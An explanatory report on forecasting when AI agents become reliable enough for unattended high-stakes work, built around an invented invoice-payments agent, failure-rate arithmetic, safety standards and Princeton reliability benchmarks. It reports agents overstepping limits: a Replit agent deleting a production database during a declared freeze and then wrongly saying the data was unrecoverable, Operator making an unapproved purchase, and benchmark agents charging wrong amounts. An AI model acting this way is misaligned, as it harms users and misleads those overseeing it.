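# Forecasting when highly reliable autonomous AI agents can be deployed

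## What is being forecast

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a company's payment system, to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step itself. Agents write software, answer customers and search records, mostly with a person watching for mistakes. It is still unclear when they will be reliable enough to work without that person. The question matters most for high-stakes tasks, where a single failure can cause serious or irreversible harm or loss. Forecasters draw on measurements of what agents can do, engineers' methods for stating and proving a failure rate, and the record of how long firms and regulators took to let earlier machines run by themselves.

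*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the literature and found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Forecasters can work with either description, since both are of a system that acts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products, including only systems that had write access to a computer and could make at least three tool calls on their own. According to the index, action raises the stakes because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote.

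In an invented example, a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, checks the supplier's bank details and issues the payment. Each case would take a clerk one hour, and the company has 10,000 cases a year, enough work for five or six full-time jobs. Most possible mistakes are minor, such as a late payment or a query sent to the wrong person. But money sent to a fraudster's account may never be recovered, which makes this a high-stakes task.

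### Assistance and automation

The company's agent could prepare each payment for a clerk to approve before any money moves, which is assistance (some researchers call it augmentation). Or the agent could issue the payment without anyone approving it first, which is automation. Unattended operation means automation in this sense, where no person approves each result before it takes effect. People may still watch a dashboard or audit a sample of last month's payments.

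Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that how much reliability a buyer needs depends on this difference. They point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reads the output before using it. Under automation, the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they write, "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". The argument assumes that reviewers check the output carefully. The invented company's clerks would have some 40 payments to approve every working day, and their attention could easily wander.

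*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The last two roles matter for payments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same scale. In ARC, the agent needs an approver's permission only in specified risky situations, such as a payment to a new bank account, and an observer can only monitor the agent. Such scales are much older than language models. Engineers drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry's levels of driving automation are similar.

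Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one do arithmetic overnight without supervision. Some agents already run unattended, so the question of when agents will do so is of little use to forecasters unless it specifies a task and a failure rate.

By late 2025, firms were giving their agents little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports survey answers from people who build agents about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the systems whose builders reported a step count, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the builders who said how they judged the output, 74% relied on people. In one of the 20 interview-based case studies, the agent recommends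 repairs to live systems and engineers carry them out. The survey reached people largely through the researchers' own networks and events, it is a year old in a fast-moving field, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed prevalence. Still, both the interviews and the survey indicate that teams got dependable systems into use by limiting the agents' autonomy.

### Success rates, failure rates and nines

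The success rate, which papers on AI often call accuracy, is the share of attempts at a stated set of tasks that succeed. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. A forecaster has to state whether that unit is a task, an hour or a step, because leaving it out leads to mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a case takes ten steps. If the steps fail independently and one wrong step spoils the case, the agent completes 0.999^10, or about 99%, of its cases correctly. Its failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 per step but about 1 in 100 per case.

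Because high success rates all look alike on paper, engineers count the nines. Two nines means 99%, three nines 99.9%, five nines 99.999%.

| Success rate per task | Nines | Average failures in 10,000 tasks | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 1,000 | about four every working day |
| 99% | two | 100 | about two a week |
| 99.9% | three | 10 | a little under one a month |
| 99.999% | five | 0.1 | one in ten years |

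Raising an agent's success rate from 99.9% to 99.999% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point but cuts failures a hundredfold. A sales demo would not show this difference. Even an agent with a 99% success rate would complete twenty cases without a failure about four times in five, and the audience then could not tell it from an agent at 99.999%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the Princeton study, that autonomous high-stakes work requires three to five nines of reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They offer this as their view, without deriving it. The range is also wide. For the invented company, it runs from ten bad payments a year to one in a decade, and a finance director might accept only the second.

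Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, over a stated exposure. That probability depends heavily on the exposure. A payments agent with three nines (99.9% of cases correct) has only a 43% chance of making no mistakes over one month, or about 833 cases (0.999^833, again assuming independent failures). With five nines (99.999%), the chance is above 99%.

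Rabanser and colleagues think that such a definition does not transfer directly to AI agents. It assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and a general-purpose agent has none of these. Such an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may encounter any web page or instruction while the software around it keeps changing. The objection seems right for agents in general, but it is much weaker for an agent doing one job in one company, where it reads one kind of document and uses one payment system, and where the finance department can define a wrong payment. Conditions change even there, as suppliers redesign their invoices and fraudsters learn, but a forecaster can at least write the conditions down. This is a good reason to forecast for a particular task in a particular setting rather than for agents in general.

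The Princeton group uses "reliability" more broadly, with good reason, to cover how an agent fails as well as how often. For example, two payments agents might each process 90% of invoices correctly. One fails on every foreign-currency invoice and no others, while the other fails on a different tenth of the invoices each time it runs. The company can use the first agent if it sends foreign-currency invoices to a clerk, but it can't automate any invoices with the second because it can't tell in advance which ones will fail.

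### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows that a capable agent can still be very unreliable. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) reports about the same numbers. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it.

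Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Much of the remaining detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked" when the database seemed empty, deserves little weight, since a language model asked to explain its conduct will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. The damage was smaller than the headlines suggest. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the records were real but the application was a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

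The deletion shows that a success rate can leave out how serious a failure is. The agent was capable enough for Lemkin to keep building with it for nine days, and the disaster was a single action among a great many. A benchmark that scores tasks as passed or failed would count the deletion as one failure, the same as a misplaced button. The deletion can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of sessions that ended well.

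The incident also blurs the line between assistance and automation. According to heise, a file of standing instructions required the agent to show Lemkin every proposed change and wait for his permission, but nothing in the software enforced this. So when the agent did what Lemkin had forbidden, it was running unattended, even though he was around.

Replit's remedy is instructive too. Until then its service had used one database for previews, testing and live data. The company began to separate them automatically, with the agent confined to the development side by default, and it announced a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot touch the code. These changes altered what the agent could reach and left the underlying model as it was. Reliability holds "under stated conditions", and here the operator could change the conditions within days, with no advance in AI at all. (Not completely,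 though: SaaStr doubted that even the new version could enforce a true code freeze.)

### Three dates

A forecast of when dependable agents will arrive can refer to any of three dates. The performance date is when agents first achieve the required failure rate, whether or not anyone can prove it. The demonstration date is when evidence from tests or use first supports the claim that agents achieve that rate. The deployment date is when agents enter regular unattended use for the task.

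Years can separate the dates when an agent becomes reliable enough, when that reliability is demonstrated, and when the agent is deployed. Suppose the invented company needed five nines (99.999%). An agent that good would make one mistake in ten years on average, but a first year without mistakes would prove little, because an agent ten times worse, at 99.99%, would have more than a one in three chance of doing the same. The agent would already be reliable enough, but nobody could tell yet. Even after the proof, deployment could have to wait for the auditors, the insurer and a board that may have other priorities. The order can also vary. An agent must be reliable enough before anyone can honestly demonstrate that it is, but a firm in a hurry can deploy it before there is any proof, or before it is good enough.

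Suppose somebody predicts in 2026 that "AI will pay invoices reliably by 2029". In 2033, people conclude that agents reached the required reliability in 2028, that a large enough trial demonstrated it in 2030, and that companies stopped using clerks for the task in 2032. The prediction was a year too late for performance, a year too early for demonstration and three years too early for deployment. Because it doesn't specify which of these it means, its maker can choose the most flattering one, and nobody can check the forecast. Most importantly, a forecast needs to specify which date it is predicting, but it also needs to state the task, the conditions and the failure rate. A demonstration forecast also needs a confidence level, and a deployment forecast needs to state how many firms must be using the agent for it to count as deployed.

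The steps of a forecast follow from these definitions. The forecaster first sets an acceptable failure rate for the task and measures how well agents perform now. One measure is their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. The forecaster then extends the trend to estimate when agents will reach the required failure rate. This is the performance date, and it may come sooner if people or software catch failures before they take effect. To estimate the demonstration date, the forecaster works out how much testing would prove that agents meet the required rate. Adding the time needed for approval, settling liability and the firm's own decision gives the deployment date. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with past cases, especially driverless cars, and with expert predictions.

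## Setting the failure rate a task can bear

To forecast when reliable agents can be deployed, a forecaster has to know how reliable they need to be. Safety engineers start by asking how much harm a failure would do. Managers more often ask whether the agent is as good as the person it would replace, or whether it saves more than its mistakes cost. For the payments agent, these questions can lead to quite different acceptable failure rates, and the company can't answer any of them until it decides what counts as a failure.

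### Severity against frequency

Many engineers use a risk matrix, a grid that plots the severity of a failure against its frequency. They mark the combinations they will tolerate, and the worse the harm, the rarer it must be. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes worldwide standards for electrical equipment, takes a similar approach in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest.

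Some protective systems spend most of their time waiting, like a valve that shuts off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give such a system a target for the chance that it fails dangerously when a demand comes. Systems that act constantly, or very often, have a target per hour instead. The table below combines the limits that PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, lists for both kinds of system with the risk-reduction figures in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation on the standard. (10^-3 means one in 1,000.)

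| Level | Chance of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The per-hour and per-demand limits are roughly equally strict for a system that faces one demand a year, even though the per-hour figures are ten thousand times smaller. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10^-9 per hour is about 10^-5 per year.

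In their survey of engineering practice, Rabanser and colleagues state that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10^-5. The limit is actually 10^-4 per demand (they omit the unit), and 10^-5 is the lower end of the SIL 4 band. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), makes 10^-5 the lowest target that anyone may set for a single system that acts on demand, and IEC considers it the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. So five nines, the top of the range that the Princeton group wants from AI agents, is also the most that the standard lets an engineer claim for one electronic safety system with a single narrow job.

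Ordinary equipment does much worse. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The first estimate is one dangerous failure in 777 demands. Correcting for shared causes of failure and for faults that yearly tests miss raises this to one in 295, or about 99.7% reliability. Most of that risk comes from the valves.

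IEC does not specify a level for particular functions, so engineers have to work it out from the risk. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for systems that act only on demand: divide the accident rate that people will tolerate by the rate of demands. The calculation is simple, and the difficulty is in choosing the tolerable rate. Suppose the pressure in a pipeline rises dangerously once every two years, and the operator will tolerate one burst in 1,000 years. The safety valve may then fail on at most 0.2% of demands (0.001 / 0.5), which is SIL 2.

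The SIL bands are a useful scale for stating how reliable an AI agent must be, but they don't come with a way to calculate whether it meets that requirement. The calculations for valves and sensors cover random hardware failures, such as parts wearing out. An agent misreading an invoice is much more like a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in design or software. IEC accepts that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, and it lets them claim a level if they have followed all the required practices.

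Aviation has a more famous target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which applies to each failure condition separately. According to a definition reproduced by Lectromec, an aircraft wiring specialist, a catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. An AI agent's overall failure rate corresponds to the whole-aircraft figure, which is a hundred times looser than the per-condition target.

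Aviation rules don't rely on a failure rate alone. The European rules, as summarized by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), allow less severe failures to be more likely, but require designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however improbable that is. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the probability rules don't apply to some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The agency instead accepts particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. This may be a better model for AI agents than the billion-hour standard, since agents also encounter situations whose probability nobody knows.

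### As good as a person

Judging an agent against people requires measuring how often people fail. The comparison seems to avoid the problem of choosing a tolerable risk, because society already tolerates the human failure rate. *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003) found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions filled at US pharmacies, an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers judged only five of the errors clinically important, about 0.1% of prescriptions. Accuracy at individual pharmacies ranged from 87.2% to 100%.

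To match these pharmacies, an agent would need 98.3% accuracy, which is less than two nines, if all errors count, and 99.9% if only the clinically important ones do. The target also depends on whether the agent is compared with the average pharmacy or the best one, and with one pharmacist or a whole pharmacy, where a second person may check the work. The standard "as good as a human" leaves these choices open, and the failure rates it could allow differ by more than a factor of ten.

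The invented company would need figures for its own clerks. Suppose an audit finds that they sent four of last year's 10,000 payments to the wrong account and never got the money back. Their failure rate is then 0.04%, if the audit found everything. An agent with the same rate would lose the company as much money on average. But with five or six clerks, one clerk's bad habits affect only about a fifth of the invoices, while a flaw in the agent affects every invoice it handles, and a fraudster who finds the flaw can exploit it until somebody notices. This is a reason to require a lower failure rate from the agent than from the clerks, though it doesn't establish how much lower.

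If the agent is much cheaper than the clerks, the company might do better to accept a few more mistakes.

### Break-even

The company gains from automating a payment if the saving is greater than the expected loss from failures. The expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure, so the agent breaks even when

tolerable failure rate = saving per task / loss per failure.

Suppose the agent saves $60 per payment, after its own running costs, and a misdirected payment loses $20,000. The tolerable failure rate is then 60 / 20,000, or 0.3%. At that rate the company would only break even, because over 10,000 payments a year the agent would save $600,000 and lose the same amount on 30 failures. The company therefore decides to hold expected losses to a third of savings, which lowers the tolerable rate to 0.1%. It can then expect ten failures a year, which would lose $200,000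 and leave $400,000 of the savings. The payments agent therefore needs a success rate of 99.9%, or three nines.

Limiting losses to a third of savings is a judgment. Ten failures a year is an average, and even if failures are independent, about one year in twenty will have 16 or more, costing at least $320,000. If one fraudster can repeat the same trick, the bad years will be much worse. A company with small reserves might want to limit losses to a tenth of savings, which would require a failure rate of 0.03%.

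The simple formula also assumes the clerks make no mistakes. If they lose 0.04% of payments, the company should compare the agent's losses with theirs, and the break-even failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.34%. The correction is small here, but it could be larger than the original break-even rate in a job where people often make expensive mistakes. An agent could then be worth using even if it saved no labor.

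The main objection to break-even is that it counts only the losses the company bears. If the agent fails to pay a small supplier and the supplier goes bankrupt, the calculation leaves out the supplier's loss. For tasks that can injure people, the company would need to put a price on the injury, and many people would reject a requirement set this way, however high the price. Break-even works best where failures cost money and the firm that chose the agent pays for them, which is close to true for payments but far from true for medicine.

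### Steps, payments and hours

The company's 0.1% limit is per payment, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a failure rate per step. If a payment has *n* steps that each fail with probability *p*, the calculation used earlier for ten steps gives a failure rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is roughly *n* times *p* when failures are rare. With ten steps, a limit of 0.1% per payment allows a failure rate of about 0.01% per step. If a vendor offers "99.9% accuracy" per step, the agent would lose about 100 payments a year, costing the company $2 million to save $600,000.

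Rates per hour need even more care, because the hours could be the clerk's working time or the agent's running time. A clerk takes an hour to process a payment, so an agent that fails on 0.1% of payments fails once per 1,000 hours of clerk's work. If the agent takes six minutes per payment, it processes ten an hour and fails once per 100 hours of running time. The second rate is ten times higher, although the agent's reliability per payment is the same.

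The same confusion can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with five nines of reliability on hour-long tasks fails once in 100,000 hours. That is ten thousand times more often than the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, and it falls just short of the loosest SIL band for continuous operation.

For payments, it matters more whether failures are counted per payment or per attempted fraud. Suppose that in a typical year fraudsters send the company 20 false notices of a change of bank details. An agent could pay every honest invoice correctly, fall for half of the frauds and still lose only ten payments in 10,000. It would meet the 99.9% requirement despite being very poor at detecting fraud, the one thing the finance director worries about. The fraudsters would also notice, and if they sent 200 notices the following year and the agent again fell for half,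 the company would lose 100 payments, although the agent hadn't changed.

The formula for pipeline valves applies here. The company tolerates ten losses a year and faces 20 attempts, so the agent may fail on half of them. If the company expects attempts to rise to 200, the agent may fail on only 5%. The single figure of 99.9% hides both the failure rate allowed per attempt and the assumed number of attempts, so stating the two separately is clearer.

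### Do high-stakes tasks need three to five nines?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton put the point at which how an agent fails stops mattering in unattended high-stakes work at three to five nines of reliability. They were answering the objection that nobody will care how an agent fails once it fails rarely enough, and that a firm might accept a 1% failure rate even if the failures were completely unpredictable. They consider 1% too high for such work. Their range does not make three nines the minimum for deployment, because an agent with predictable failures can be usable at a lower rate, as the one that failed only on foreign-currency invoices was at 90%.

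A three-nines agent breaks even if a failure costs 1,000 times what a success saves, and a five-nines agent if it costs 100,000 times as much. If a success saves $60, those failures cost $60,000 and $6 million. Many high-stakes tasks involve losses of that size, so the range of three to five nines is reasonable, but it is too wide to serve as a forecasting target. The authors expect each additional nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last. If they are right, the choice between three and five could change the forecast date by years.

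A researcher at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, sets a lower bar, writing that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. An agent at 98% breaks even if a failure costs 50 times the saving. For the payments agent, that means a failure would cost $3,000, so 98% would suit a company whose invoices were much smaller.

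The pharmacies in the 2003 study had an accuracy of 98.3%, and patients still fill their prescriptions there. Most of the errors were unimportant, and counting only the clinically important ones, the pharmacies came very close to 99.9%. Human performance is therefore a weak argument against requiring 99.9% from an agent, but a much stronger one against requiring 99.999%, which is about a hundred times better than the pharmacies managed even on important errors. Anyone who asks for five nines from an agent in a similar job needs to explain why it should be so much more reliable than people. The possibility that one flaw will affect every case at once is a decent explanation, but it has to be argued for the particular agent and task.

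The group also argues that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. This seems right when all else is equal, which is rare. An agent that summarizes internal meetings unattended has a great deal of autonomy, but it can get one in ten summaries wrong without much harm. An agent that proposes drug doses to a tired doctor needs to be far more reliable, even though it has very little autonomy.

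In its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, ties the need for controls to three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design enables it to do. The report lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible actions.

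Reversibility can matter as much as autonomy. If the agent pays the wrong supplier and the supplier is honest, the money comes back, and the company loses perhaps $300 in staff time. The break-even rate for such mistakes is 60 / 300, or 20%. With the same autonomy, the agent could make these mistakes 67 times as often as mistakes that lose $20,000. A company can therefore sometimes relax the requirement without improving the agent, for example by having the bank hold payments to new accounts for two days. Autonomy is better treated as one influence on the expected loss than as a separate rule.

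### Failures of different severity

A single average failure rate works only if all failures do about the same amount of harm, and the Replit deletion showed how much that harm can vary. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents.

An agent with a lower success rate can be the better choice if its failures cost less. Suppose one payments agent fails on 1% of invoices, always by paying late, at a cost of $100 per failure. Its expected loss is $1 per invoice. Another agent has an extra nine of reliability, failing on only 0.1% of invoices, but each failure loses $20,000, so its expected loss is $20 per invoice.

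The company therefore needs a limit for each kind of failure, much as aircraft designers have one for each failure condition. It might set these:

| Failure | Loss each time | Limit per payment | Expected frequency | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment or misdirected query | $100 | 2% | 200 a year | $20,000 |
| Payment lost for good | $20,000 | 0.1% | 10 a year | $200,000 |
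| Whole payment run diverted | $2 million | 0.0001% | one in 100 years | $20,000 |

Lost payments account for most of the expected losses, so the 99.9% requirement applies to them. The agent may make minor mistakes much more often, so it could meet all three limits and still score below 98% on a test that counted every mistake. The other two rows bring total expected losses to $240,000, or 40% of savings, so a company that insisted on losing no more than a third of savings would have to tighten at least one limit.

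The failure in the bottom row is the hardest to deal with. Its expected loss is no greater than that of late payments, but it could end the business, so expected loss is a poor guide to the risk. For similar reasons, the Princeton group keeps its safety score out of its overall average and treats any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. The company is also unlikely to be able to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate from 10,000 payments a year. It would do better to copy the aviation rules, assume that the agent will eventually try to send the whole run to one account, and have the bank refuse payments above a fixed daily total.

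## Measuring how dependable an agent is today

The payments company has set its limit at 0.1% of payments lost and now needs to know how close current agents come to it. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give an agent each task once and report the share it completes. A single run per task can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. Researchers therefore run each task several times and measure either pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

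Take the two payments agents from earlier, one of which fails only on foreign-currency invoices and the other at random. If the company runs each invoice five times, it gets these results:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on foreign-currency invoices | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

A vendor could quote pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and truthfully advertise five nines for the agent that fails at random. That measure suits tasks where someone can review the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can. An unattended payments agent gets no second attempt, because the first one moves the money. A supplier who sends an invoice every month would care about pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed. With the random agent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the next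 five payments goes wrong.

Real agents fall between these two. Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, cites a result in which an agent's success rate drops from 69.2% on one attempt to 46.2% when it must succeed four times in a row. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been 23% (0.692^4). If it had always passed or always failed each task, the figure would have stayed at 69.2%. So some of its failures recurred on the same tasks, while others were intermittent.

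### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues did much more than repeat runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one correct answer. People typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules, and changes bookings or issues refunds. The grader then compares the final database with the correct one. This task is much closer to paying invoices than GAIA is, because the agent changes records and moves money.

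The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline test, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Faulty tasks make agents look worse than they are. When the group dropped them, success rates rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results better.

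Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its word choices. Runs still differed, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers running the models.

The researchers then made conditions harder. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of the agents' tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the log to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

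The group uses all this to calculate twelve scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The scores cover four dimensions: consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. The table below gives the most useful scores from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online scoreboard, which combines the two benchmarks.

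| Score | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% to 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Same outcome each run | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same order of actions each run | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
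| Overall reliability (excludes safety) | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.85 |

Even the most accurate agent fails one task in five, so none of the 15 reaches a single nine on these tests.

### Consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2*p* − 1)^2,

and the group averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04.

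The best score on the tracker is 0.87. An agent would score about that if all five runs had the same outcome on 80% of tasks and one run differed from the other four on each remaining task (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.36). Overall, 4% of its runs would then differ from the usual outcome for their task. If the usual outcome is a correct payment, this error rate is 40 times the company's limit.

An agent that fails every time also scores 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which completes only 16.7% of tasks, has a consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. Consistency is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate. A high enough success rate also guarantees high consistency, because an agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)^2 when *a* is above one half. At 99.9%, that minimum is 0.996. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent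 would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are nowhere near perfect. That is fair, but it means that low consistency mostly reflects how much agents still have to improve. Consistency isn't an additional requirement for an agent that already meets the company's limit.

Five runs are also very few. An agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2, because five flips sometimes agree. The score therefore makes erratic agents look slightly more consistent than they are.

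The steps an agent takes can matter as well as the result. The Princeton group found that agents take much the same kinds of action from run to run, but in varying order. Suppose the payments agent usually checks the bank details before it pays, but sometimes pays first. Paying first does no harm when the details are right, but it loses the money when they are wrong.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suspects that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their success rates.

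### Robustness

Each robustness score is an agent's success rate under harder conditions divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but did worse when only the wording of the request changed. The agent with the lowest score, 0.76, lost about a quarter of its successes.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but struggle with changes in wording. One reason may be that the fault test is easy. In their published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls fail at first, but the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. Those retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so if the experiment ran as printed, the agent saw a fault on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, it would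 see no faults about four times in five. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a bank's payment system going down for an afternoon.

The tests also leave out attackers. The group chose to simulate only ordinary variation and accidental faults, which would be enough for many jobs. But attackers are the payments company's main source of lost money, because a forged notice of new bank details is written to look like an ordinary one.

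### Confidence as a warning

A company could tolerate a fairly high failure rate if the agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, because a clerk could handle those. The Princeton group splits this ability into calibration and discrimination.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers group tasks by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. If an agent claims 90% confidence on a group of tasks but succeeds at 55% of them, the gap for that group is 0.35.

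Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A payments agent that gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use those confidence reports to work out which tenth of the invoices to check.

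Agents' calibration has improved noticeably. On Princeton University's tracker, all five agents with success rates above 70% score at least 0.80 for calibration, while the three below 30% score 0.56 or less. Discrimination has improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than chance.

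The difference between 0.54 and 0.75, the best score, matters a good deal. Suppose the company sends a clerk the tenth of payments the agent is least confident about. If failures are rare, and confidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for successes and failures, the clerk would see about 13% of the failures at a discrimination of 0.54 and about 37% at 0.75, so even the better agent would let most of its failures through.

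The airline results are worse than these averages suggest. For most models there, accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than accepting answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to sort good results from bad. The researchers asked each agent to rate itself because most customers of commercial models have no access to the models' inner workings. A separate checker might give better warnings, so these results show only the limits of self-assessment.

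### Broken rules

In 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it bought some for $31.43 without his permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase. A test that checked only whether the eggs arrived might count this as a success.

The Princeton group therefore has a language model read the log of each airline task for violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent, charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score covers only the tasks with one. The researchers give the worst violation in each task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity, and subtract the average weight from 1. Safety combines the two scores:

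safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

The agent ranked second on Princeton University's tracker broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, which gives it a compliance score of 0.94. Its safety score, which combines compliance with a harm score of 0.47, is still 0.97.

Recent models break far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations are rare. The most common violation across all models is charging or refunding an incorrect amount. This is probably the study's most relevant finding for a company that wants an agent to issue payments. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Princeton project that used language models to search agents' logs, also found agents misusing credit cards when they booked flights.

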